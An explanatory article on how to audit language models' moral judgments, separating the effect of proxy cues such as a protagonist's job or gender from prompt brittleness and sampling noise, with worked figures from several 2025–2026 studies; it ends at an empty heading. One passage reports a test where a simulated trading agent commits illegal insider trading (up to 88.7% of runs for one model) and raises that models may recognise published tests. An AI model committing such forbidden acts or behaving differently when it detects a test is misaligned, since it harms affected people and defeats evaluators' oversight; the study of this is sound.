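# Separating proxy-cue sensitivity from general prompt brittleness in AI moral evaluations

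## What must an audit show before it blames a cue for a moral judgment?

A moral evaluation tests how a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, judges human conduct. The tester gives the model many short dilemmas, and the model answers each with a verdict from a fixed set. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Four models had to choose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post holds too little information to decide.

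Researchers also use such evaluations for audits, in which they change a detail that has no bearing on the moral question and check whether the verdict changes. The suspected detail is usually a proxy cue, a surface feature such as a name, a tone or a loaded word that tends to accompany a moral verdict in data but is not a reason for it. The GenMO dataset consists of parallel stories that differ only in the protagonist's gender, and according to *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026), its makers found systematic gender bias in models' moral opinions. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, inserted emotionally charged but morally irrelevant material into existing moral benchmarks and reports that judgments shifted by over 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios. Such a figure measures how far verdicts moved after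 an edit. To learn how much of that movement the cue caused, an auditor also has to know how far verdicts move after edits that contain no cue.

An invented dilemma makes the difficulty concrete:

> Dana, a car salesperson, promised to help her brother move house on Saturday. On Friday a friend offers her a ticket to a concert that same afternoon. She tells her brother that she has to wait in for a plumber, and goes to the concert. Was what Dana did acceptable or wrong?

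The cue edit, which adds, removes or swaps the cue under test, here replaces "a car salesperson" with "a nurse". Neither the promise nor the lie depends on Dana's job, but the two jobs have very different reputations. In the December 2025 poll behind Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, 75% of Americans rated the ethics of nurses high or very high, against 7% for car salespeople. A model that learned from text by people with these opinions might treat the job as evidence about Dana's character and judge the same lie more mildly in a nurse. If the verdict moves from "wrong" to "acceptable", the model may be going easier on nurses, but the verdict could also have changed for reasons unrelated to nurses.

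### Brittleness and noise

Prompt brittleness is a model's tendency to change its answer after any kind of edit that leaves the meaning unchanged. The verdict may also change, for example, if the friend offers Dana "a seat at a concert" instead of "a ticket to a concert". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray spaces and rewordings to standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. These edits accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's performance, and the commercial models in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, were also affected. *Brittlebench* counts an edit as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the correct answer nor removes information needed to answer the question. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so auditors need people to judge whether an edit preserves the meaning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers read 100 of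 their edited dilemmas, and both found the core conflict intact in every one.

Sampling noise is the variation between answers when the same prompt is repeated. A language model assigns probabilities to what could come next and samples from them, so a verdict with a probability of 70% will appear in roughly seven of ten repeats. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. Many auditors try to avoid prediction noise by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely continuation. This does not fully work on ordinary servers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, explains that the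 load on a server changes how many requests it processes together, which changes the order of additions inside the model and therefore how the results are rounded. *GYROval* (2026) cites the lab's finding that one large model produced 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

An audit must show that a cue's effect exceeds the baseline instability, which is brittleness and sampling noise combined. This baseline varies too much between tests for an auditor to use a figure from another test. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, small surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of unchanged dilemmas. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one model to reword its prompts, tested four others on 262 matched pairs, and found no statistically reliable shift in the average choice. The two findings are compatible because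 individual answers can flip in both directions without changing the average.

### Three parts of one shift

It helps to write the shift that an auditor observes as a sum:

**observed shift = effect of the cue + effect of having edited the text at all + sampling error**

The shift here is the change in the probability of the verdict "wrong". Suppose a model answers "wrong" in 14 of 20 runs when Dana sells cars and in 10 of 20 when she is a nurse. The raw shift is a fall of 20 percentage points. With so few runs, the standard error of that difference (its typical size by chance alone) is about 15 points, so the fall may be only sampling error. Repeatedly sampling the same prompt measures this error, and more repeats shrink it. With 2,000 runs of each version, the standard error drops to about 1.5 points, and a 20-point fall would be far larger than chance produces.

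Even so, the auditor could not yet attribute those 20 points to the job. Repeated runs show that the two prompts get different answers, but any two prompts might. To estimate the effect of editing the text at all, the auditor needs a control edit, a change of comparable size that leaves both the cue and the moral question alone. Any shift it produces consists only of the edit's effect and sampling error. If "a seat at a concert" lowers the share of "wrong" by 10 points, again over 2,000 runs, then editing alone could account for half of the original fall. The remainder is the excess effect, which is the effect of the cue edit minus the effect of the control edits on the same dilemmas. One control edit on one dilemma gives a poor estimate of it, because a different harmless rewording might have lowered the share by only 2 points, or raised it. Auditors therefore average over many dilemmas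 and, where they can, over several control edits.

An audit that tests many cues can also mistake sampling error for a cue effect. Someone who tests forty job titles will find a few that appear to matter just by chance. The remedy is to define a family of tests, the set of comparisons over which the audit limits its false findings, and to require stronger evidence for each comparison in it.

The sum holds exactly for the signed shift, which is the average change in the probability of a given verdict, counting increases as positive and decreases as negative. Many audits instead report the flip rate, the share of dilemmas whose verdict differs after an edit, regardless of direction. Flip rates do not add exactly, because a cue may undo a flip that the editing would have caused. Sampling noise also does not cancel out over many dilemmas, since every chance disagreement counts as another flip.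 One should therefore expect a flip rate well above zero even when the cue has no effect, so the figure means little without a second flip rate for comparison.

### The gender swap on MedQA

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this most clearly, though its example is medical rather than moral. It uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions that each describe a patient and offer four answers. Yang and colleagues removed every question in which the patient's gender mattered clinically, along with those that did not ask for a diagnosis, and kept 919. Changing the patient's gender in these questions should not change a model's answer, so anyone who saw many changed answers would suspect gender bias.

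The cue edit swapped all gendered terms, such as "he" for "she" and "male" for "female". For the control edit, another model, GPT-5.2, reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each question. It was instructed to keep the meaning and to change about the same share of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) as the gender swap did. Two "distilled" versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate it, then answered the original and both edited versions of each question. One had 8 billion parameters and the other had 70 billion.

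| Model | Answers flipped by gender swap | Answers flipped by matched paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

The 8B model changed its diagnosis on about 137 of 919 questions when only the patient's gender changed, and on about 130 when the gender stayed the same but a sentence was reworded. To test this gap of seven questions, Yang and colleagues resampled the 919 questions with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated both flip rates each time. The flip rate for the gender swap was no higher than the rate for the paraphrase in 27.2% of the resamples, which is the p-value in the table, so the gap gives no grounds for blaming gender.

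The 70B model was steadier under both edits, but here the gender swap did flip more answers than the paraphrase, by about 13 questions. Jensen–Shannon divergence also captures shifts too small to flip an answer, by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to the four answers before and after an edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 70B model, it averaged 0.041 after the gender swap and 0.032 after the paraphrase (p = 0.016); for the 8B model, the averages were 0.101 and 0.096 (p = 0.285). So there is some evidence that the larger model responded to gender in particular. However, the gender swap's flip rate exceeded the paraphrase's by only 1.4 percentage points, a much smaller effect than its raw flip rate of 7.4% would suggest. The evidence is also fragile, because treating the four tests as one family and dividing the usual 0.05 threshold by four would require p below 0.0125, and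 neither result for the 70B model meets that.

The published MedQA results include no repeats of the unchanged question, so it is unclear how much of the 14.1% comes from brittleness and how much from sampling noise. This matters little for judging the gender swap, because the same noise affects both edits and the comparison is between their totals. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added controls to several published audits of demographic bias.

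### A cue always arrives in words

Even with a matched control, a cue edit changes more than one variable. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it changes both the attribute and the words that express it. In Dana's case, "a nurse" is shorter than "a car salesperson". It may also suggest shift work, which would make a free Saturday scarcer and the broken promise easier to forgive. An audit estimates the average effect of the wordings it used. To extend the result to the protagonist's job in general, the auditor needs the effect to hold across several ways of expressing that job.

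Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, varied the user's profession. Four scripted messages conveyed one of twenty roles, such as physician or car salesperson, and the model then rated the wrongness of an act from 0 to 100. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average rating for breaking the law differed by 36.2 points between the mildest role and the harshest. The researchers ran each combination of role and act 30 times and found the differences between roles far larger than sampling noise could explain. But each role had only one script, matched to the others in length and structure but different in content. The study also had no role-free condition, because in pilot runs the models attributed some profession to the user even after a generic opening. The 36.2-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the role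 apart from its script. Fourie and colleagues acknowledge that other phrasings would have produced other ratings, but expect the overall pattern to hold. That seems plausible for a gap this large, but confirming it would require a rerun with several scripts per role.

### What the audit has to claim

An audit that blames a cue must show that **the cue moves verdicts more than comparable edits without the cue, or moves them in a different direction.** Direction matters because two edits can have the same flip rate but different effects. Suppose that in 100 dilemmas the change to "nurse" flips 14 verdicts, all from "wrong" to "acceptable", while a harmless rewording also flips 14, seven each way. The cue lowers the share of "wrong" verdicts by 14 percentage points, while the rewording leaves it unchanged. The MedQA tests would miss this difference because flip rate and Jensen–Shannon divergence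 both ignore direction.

Control edits cannot show whether the model ought to respond to the cue. Yang and colleagues say that their method assesses sensitivity, not appropriateness. Dana's job is irrelevant to a lie about a plumber. But if she had walked past an injured cyclist, many people would think that a nurse had a stronger duty to stop, and a model whose verdict changed with her job would be responding to a moral reason. Fourie and colleagues argue that we should expect some divergence between roles even over killing, and give soldiers in combat and physicians caring for the terminally ill as examples. They see the open problem as where the acceptable bounds lie. Before the test, an auditor has to establish by moral argument that the detail is irrelevant to the dilemma, and the statistics can then show whether the model responded to it.

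## How far do moral answers move when only order, wording or format changes?

The baseline depends heavily on what the researcher changes. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit posts, small edits to the text of a dilemma flipped fewer than a tenth of verdicts, but changes to how they asked for the verdict flipped more than a fifth. In another study, one small model switched nearly all its valid answers when the researchers changed the option labels and added one sentence of instruction. An auditor can therefore find very different baselines for the same model and dilemmas, and has to work out which one suits the cue edit being tested.

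### Option labels and order

The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto generated such scenarios automatically and had language models choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". He reported that most models, like most people, would rather save humans than pets and larger groups than smaller ones. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced his results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with 50,000 scenarios. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

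A model that always picks the second option should show no preferences, so Oh and Demberg suspected a fault in the scenarios. They found that Takemoto's program had distributed the characters unevenly between the two cases. In scenarios that compared men with women, choosing "Case 1" counted as favouring the men 6,249 times and the women only 2,126 times. An auditor would have reported a bias towards men in a model that always answered "Case 1" and a bias towards women in one that always answered "(B)", although both models ignored gender.

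Counterbalancing presents each alternative equally often in each position, so any bias towards one position favours both alternatives equally and cancels out in the average. Oh and Demberg regenerated the scenarios with counterbalanced positions and tested more models. Two versions of the open model OLMo now showed hardly any preference on many of the dimensions, because they chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios whatever it contained. Larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, still showed some preferences, but many of these differed from those Takemoto had reported.

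Counterbalancing corrects the average, but individual answers still change with the prompt's wording and format. Of the four open models Oh and Demberg tested, Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent, but it still chose a different scenario in 19.8% of cases when the labels became "(A)" and "(B)". Using different separators between the instructions and the scenarios changed about 11% of its choices, as did rephrasing "Respond with one word only" as a question. It gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of cases. These rates include sampling noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 0.6.

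The results for Mistral 7B show why testing only one kind of swap can mislead. The model changed its choice in 10% of cases when Oh and Demberg swapped the two labels but left the scenarios in place, and in 78% when they swapped the scenarios but left the labels in place. They infer that the model prefers a certain label. But a model that chose by label should also have changed its choice when the labels moved, so a preference for a certain position fits the two figures better.

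Instability also varies with which groups are compared. For each dimension, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios in which the two groups differed only in that dimension. They counted a flip whenever the original prompt, an altered prompt and its "(A)/(B)" version did not all produce the same answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average flip rate was 16% when the choice was between humans and pets, and 70% when it was between men and women. The model may have no strong preference between saving men and saving women, in which case trivial features of the prompt can determine the answer. An audit of gender bias would then be testing the model where its answers are least stable.

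Newer commercial models are sensitive to order too. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty or sanctity, and the pairs came in six blocks of differing severity. The researchers tried to derive a ranking of the principles from each model's choices in each block, but some choices were too contradictory to produce one. Reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking or the contradictions in 26 of 30 combinations of model and block. In one block, the principle Grok had ranked as the worst to violate fell to sixth of seven.

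Sampling noise can't explain these reversals, because Wasson and colleagues read the answer probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. However, they had to run all five models without reasoning, and a model that reasons first might be steadier. Their data also show that averaging can mislead. When each model's choices were pooled over both orders and all six blocks, four of the five models had a tidy ranking with physical harm at the top, much like the typical human ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual block.

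### What "yes" and "no" conceal

If someone asks "Do you approve of what Dana did? Answer yes or no", a "yes" is at once a favourable verdict on Dana, an affirmative reply, a particular word and the option printed first. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these with 1.35 million queries about twenty moral dilemmas. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Some of the models, such as Claude Opus 5, date from the summer of 2026.

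The method starts from a pair of opposite questions. Let p₊ be the probability that the model sides with Dana when "yes" does so ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability when "no" does so ("Do you oppose?"). A consistent model sides with her equally often either way. The bias is the difference between the two:

**b = p₊ − p₋**

It is 0 for a consistent model, +1 for one that says "yes" to both questions and −1 for one that says "no" to both. Huang measured b with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first, and split it into two parts:

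**word pull = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2**

**position pull = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2**

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias. With "yes" printed first, b averaged −0.91, so the model mostly said it neither approved nor opposed. With "no" first, Huang's figures imply a b of about −0.49. The word pull is therefore −0.70, towards "no", and the position pull is −0.21, towards whichever option came last. Huang had fewer usable answers for this estimate than planned, but the effect is far too large for that to matter much.

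To separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of affirming, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, as in "A for yes, B for no", and varied the letters, their order and the question independently. Huang calls the remaining pull towards affirming whatever the question proposes "verdict attachment". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the yes-no test, with a b of −0.08, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.58. A pull away from the word "yes" may have offset the pull towards affirming.

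That result depends on how one reverses the question. In the main experiment, Huang changed only the verb, from "approve" to "oppose". When Huang instead asked Luna a full question about the opposite course of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, and the intervals included zero. The +0.42 may thus reflect how Luna handles "approve" and "oppose" more than a general tendency to agree.

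Each kind of counterbalancing cancels a different bias. Averaging over both printed orders of the answers removes bias toward a position, and averaging over both assignments of letters removes bias toward a label. Neither removes verdict attachment, because the model can still affirm the question whatever the letter or position of that answer. To remove verdict attachment from the estimate of a model's view, an auditor also has to average over a question and its opposite, which works only if the two are true opposites.

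A constant pull toward one answer does not by itself create a cue effect if the original and edited dilemmas use the same format, but it can hide one. If a model answers "no" to nearly everything, Dana's job can have little effect on its answers. Huang found this pattern across dilemmas, with the biases largest where a model's answers were close to evenly split and disappearing where they clearly favored one side.

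All 23 configurations had at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero. Huang did not adjust these intervals for the number of comparisons, so a few of the small biases may be due to chance. More reasoning usually reduced the largest word and position biases. Claude Opus 5 had several clear biases without reasoning and only small ones with maximum reasoning. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, maximum reasoning removed most of the position bias but left the word bias in place.

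### The wording of the question

Trolley problems show how much the wording of a question can matter. In the lever version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, more often endorsing the sacrifice of one person to save five. They used a single prompt for each dilemma, and the lever prompt began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?"

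Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. He also tried three variations: swapping "Yes or No" for "No or Yes", describing the scenario instead of naming it, and replacing "Should I pull the lever?" with "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the percentage of "Yes" answers to the trolley problem, from 100 requests per cell.

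| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| "No or Yes" | 14 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Scenario described | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| "Morally permissible" | 99 | 100 | 97 | 100 |

GPT-4o's share of "Yes" answers to pulling the lever rose from 14% to 99%. On the original prompt, it answered "No" in only 17% of cases and refused or gave no clear answer in the other 69%. Counting refusals as rejections of the utilitarian option would make this look like a moral reversal, when the model had mostly gone from not answering to answering.

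Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the words "Should I", which ask for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because replacing only the opening sentence with a description of the scenario also raised the figure to 100%. The refusals seem to have occurred only when the prompt both asked for advice and named the problem without describing it.

"Should" and "morally permissible" also may not mean the same thing, since an act can be permissible without being what one ought to do. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o-mini answered "Yes" in 7% of cases when asked whether the user should push the man and in 92% when asked whether pushing him was permissible. Someone could consistently hold both views, so this 85-point shift is weak evidence of brittleness. The same model's answers to the trolley problem are suspect because it kept answering "Yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings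 of "Yes" and "No". Its 100% "Yes" rate on that problem may reflect the kind of bias toward particular words that Huang measured more than any utilitarian view.

GPT-4o's answers changed even without an edit to the prompt. On 5 March 2026, it answered "Yes" to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 requests. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered "Yes" in 14% of 100 requests. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters but did not record the data that could have confirmed it. An auditor who tests the original dilemmas one week and the edited ones the next could easily mistake such a change for the effect of a cue.

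### Editing the story and changing the format

Trolley problems are few and famous, and probably appear in models' training data. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Reddit posts, which are more varied, and chose ones from early 2025 to reduce overlap with training data. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to make three kinds of small edit to each post: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the edited posts. To limit chance differences, the researchers compared each new verdict with the most common of three verdicts on the unedited post.

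Adding a sentence flipped 8.1% of verdicts, removing one flipped 7.9% and changing a detail flipped 6.9%, for 7.5% overall. The flips went about equally in all directions, so these edits did not systematically raise or lower the blame on the narrator. Repeated runs on the unedited posts disagreed about as often, so much of the 7.5% may be sampling noise. Retelling the same story from another point of view flipped far more verdicts.

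Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the story unchanged and varied the protocol, meaning how the task was set up. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another moved the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model before the user's text. The last gave the model only the post, with no instructions, and a second model sorted the free-form reply into one of the five verdicts.

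| Model | Small edits to the story | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Free-form reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 7.5% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

The first column is not directly comparable with the others. It covers all the posts, and in most of them the models blamed the other party, the verdict that flipped least. The protocol figures come from 100 unedited posts, selected so that GPT-4.1 had given each of four verdicts equally often. This sample has a much larger share of verdicts that flip easily, such as "no one is at fault", so part of the gap between 7.5% and 22% comes from the choice of posts. With 100 posts per model, each protocol figure also has a standard error of three to five points.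 Even so, GPT-4.1's 39% is high for a model that gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of unchanged posts.

Changing the protocol shifted verdicts in a consistent direction, unlike the small edits. On these posts, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases under the standard prompt. Without instructions, that share fell to 9.2%, and 21% of replies contained no verdict. Most replies to posts without instructions offered sympathy and practical advice. The choice of protocol therefore matters to an audit even when the original and edited dilemmas are tested under the same one, because it determines how much blame there is for a cue to shift.

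The 55% for free-form replies needs particular caution, because some of the flips among the five verdicts must come from errors by the model that sorted the replies. When two people sorted 100 of these replies, with ambiguous ones deliberately overrepresented, they agreed on 66.1%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 88.7% when they only had to say whether the reply blamed the narrator.

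Huang obtained much more consistent results from free text. The models had to say in their own words which of two courses they would take, and a second model recorded the decision. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The decisions also correlated with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, with a median correlation of 0.87. The main difference is probably that Huang asked for a decision between two options, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not ask for a decision and then had to sort the replies into five categories. Free text itself does not seem to make moral answers unstable.

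Reasoning did not stop verdicts from changing with the protocol either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave 1,200 original and edited posts to o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking, and 19.4% of verdicts flipped between protocols. QwQ-32B often rechecked its conclusions but was still the least stable of the four. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Huang's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that some newer models gain more from reasoning.

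### The size of the edit

A cue edit usually changes a few words, so it matters how the baseline grows with the amount of text changed. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) investigated this in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, using a well-known test in which a simulated trading agent can commit illegal insider trading. They altered seven features irrelevant to the decision: the names of the AI system, the company, the manager and the stock, the names of the agent's tools, the formatting, and the wording of the messages. Two further classes of variant combined several of these changes. They ran each variant 300 times on each of seven models.

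To compare the classes, Libert and colleagues used Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two categorical variables are related. Here, the variables are the variant of the prompt and whether the agent broke the law. With only two possible outcomes, the formula is

**V = √(χ² / n)**

where n is the number of runs and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the variant made no difference. V runs from 0 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in outcomes that goes with the choice of variant.

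V was between 0.11 and 0.16 for changes to the names of the stock, the tools, the AI system and the manager. It was 0.20 to 0.25 for changes to the formatting and to the company's name, which recurs in the email addresses. V exceeded 0.53 for every class of change to the wording. So changing the manager's name accounts for one or two percent of the variation in the agent's behaviour, while rewording accounts for more than a quarter. The low values are not far above what chance alone would give, which is a V of about 0.05 with three variants of 300 runs each.

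These values are averages over the four models that broke the law at least once, and a single variant could have a much larger effect. Llama 3.3 70B committed insider trading in 0% of runs with some company names and in up to 88.7% with other variants. The other three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never did so in 27,000 runs. They may have a stable tendency to avoid insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise a published test. Libert and colleagues note that their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

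They therefore wrote three new scenarios, including one in which an agent must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without its manager's permission. They tested nine models, most of them newer than those in the trading test, on five full paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of severity, with 100 runs per combination. Each model's largest gap between paraphrases in how often it took the action was between 46 and 99 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 99 and GPT-5.4 at 97. Each model had fifteen such gaps, one for each scenario and severity level, so typical gaps are smaller, and several models were almost perfectly stable in the chemical scenario.

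Changing "a car salesperson" to "a nurse" in Dana's story alters about as much text as changing the manager's name in the trading test, so its baseline should be much closer to a name swap's than to a full paraphrase's. An auditor who used full paraphrases for comparison could miss a real effect of the job. The average for name swaps is a closer comparison, but an auditor who relied on it could still be misled by a single name with an atypical effect.

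## How much of the movement is chance in the sampling of answers?

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of calling Dana's lie "wrong", and an auditor asks it the identical question in two batches of ten. The share of "wrong" answers will match between batches less than one time in five, and on average the two shares will differ by 17.6 percentage points. All of that difference is sampling noise, since the prompt never changed. The average difference is smaller when the model answers more consistently, but it is still 10 points when the probability of "wrong" is 90%. Larger batches reduce the noise slowly. With 100 answers in each batch, the average difference at a 50% probability is still 5.6 points.

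This noise averages out over many dilemmas only if the auditor keeps the sign of each difference. Among 200 dilemmas that each have a 50% chance of a "wrong" answer, the share of "wrong" rises by 20 points between the batches in some and falls by 20 in about as many. An average of the unsigned differences counts both as 20, so it stays near 17.6 points however many dilemmas the auditor adds. In a signed average, the rises and falls cancel, so the expected value is zero. The standard error of the signed average is 1.6 points with 200 dilemmas and shrinks with more.

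The flip rate also counts changes in both directions, so random changes add up instead of cancelling out. If a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p, two answers to the same prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an evenly split dilemma and 18% when p is 90%. When Huang repeated identical prompts three to fourteen days later, GPT-5.6 Luna changed 14.4% of its answers, but its average stance moved by only 0.001, with an interval from −0.024 to 0.026.

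Unsigned measures are still useful to auditors because a cue can raise blame in some dilemmas and lower it in others, and these shifts can cancel out in a signed average. But auditors then need to know what value the measure would take if nothing had changed.

### Repeating the unchanged prompt

A single answer per prompt isn't enough to estimate how much of the movement is chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) likens relying on one answer to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a random draw as a fixed property and attribute its variation to something else, in this case the prompt. Romanou and colleagues found that harmless edits account for up to half of the variance in performance, but they ran each prompt once, so their figure includes sampling noise. They describe it as an upper bound.

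The simplest remedy is to measure test-retest agreement, the share of dilemmas on which a model gives the same verdict every time it gets the same prompt. This share falls as the number of runs grows. A model that gives one of two verdicts with 90% probability will give the same verdict throughout 82% of pairs of runs, 73% of sets of three and 35% of sets of ten. Agreement figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. Some researchers instead repeat the whole baseline and compare averages. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) did this and found drifts of 1.1 to 2.5 points.

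Another option is to count how many answers match the most common one. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports this for 19 model configurations that rated healthcare stories on people's responsibility and other moral questions, ten times per condition. The median model chose its most common rating in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. The paper compares this with a chance level of 20% on a five-point scale, but that baseline is too low. If ten ratings are chosen at random, the most common one makes up more than 20% of them about 99 times in 100.

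Normalized entropy takes the whole spread of answers into account. For K possible verdicts that appear in shares p₁ to p_K, it is

**NE = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K**

with verdicts that never appear contributing zero. NE is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over all K verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated it from 15 answers to each of 200 Reddit posts, with five possible verdicts. If 14 answers blame the narrator and one blames no one, NE is 0.15; if the split is 12 to 3, it is 0.31. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek's average is therefore about what one stray answer in 15 would produce on every post, though a mixture of unanimous and badly split posts would give the same number.

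Entropy also helps predict which verdicts will flip after an edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips relative to run 1. If they had used run 1 for both, an odd answer in that run would have raised both the entropy and the flip rate, creating a spurious correlation. The correlation they found ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek.

Fifteen answers still miss a good deal of uncertainty. A model with a 5% chance of giving a different verdict on each answer will produce 15 identical answers, and an entropy of zero, 46% of the time.

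### A noise floor recalculated

Models contradicted themselves on 4–13% of unchanged posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this rate as a noise floor and conclude that the 7.5% of verdicts that flipped after small edits is largely within it. But the two percentages measure different things. The noise floor counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas a flip means that one run on the edited post differed from the most common of three verdicts on the original. The noise floor therefore includes more opportunities for chance disagreement.

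The size of the mismatch is easy to work out for two verdicts. Let q be the probability of the less likely one. Three runs agree if they all give the likelier verdict, with probability (1 − q)³, or all give the other, with probability q³. The share of posts without three identical verdicts is therefore

**1 − (1 − q)³ − q³ = 3q(1 − q)**

If the edit has no effect, a single new run differs from the model's likelier verdict with probability q. The ratio of the like-for-like floor to the published one is therefore q / [3q(1 − q)], which simplifies to 1 / [3(1 − q)]. This ratio is about one third when q is close to zero and two thirds when q is one half. The most common of three verdicts will occasionally be the less likely one, which raises the ratio for values of q in between but does not change either limit. The ratio for every post is within these limits, so the average over all posts is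 too.

| Model | Posts without three identical verdicts | Like-for-like floor | Flips after small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |

GPT-4.1's flip rate is almost three times the top of its noise range. Sampling noise can explain little more than a third of those flips, and most of the rest must be brittleness. Claude's rate is also clearly above its noise floor and Qwen's is slightly above, while noise alone could account for all of DeepSeek's flips. The four models have nearly the same flip rate, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-4.1's answers are stable when the prompt stays the same but change with small edits, whereas DeepSeek's vary about as much without any edit.

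The calculation is less exact with five possible verdicts. If a model were evenly split among all five, the ratio would be five sixths. GPT-4.1's floor would then be 3.3% and Claude's 5.2%, both still below their flip rates. Qwen's would be 8.2%, which is above its flip rate, so the result for Qwen is the least certain of the three. An even five-way split is probably uncommon, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded only 40 of 2,939 posts for drawing three different verdicts from a model in three runs.

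An auditor can avoid this calculation by running the unedited prompt once more and counting how often the new verdict differs from the most common of the earlier three. This treats the unedited and edited prompts the same way.

### Reshuffling the answers

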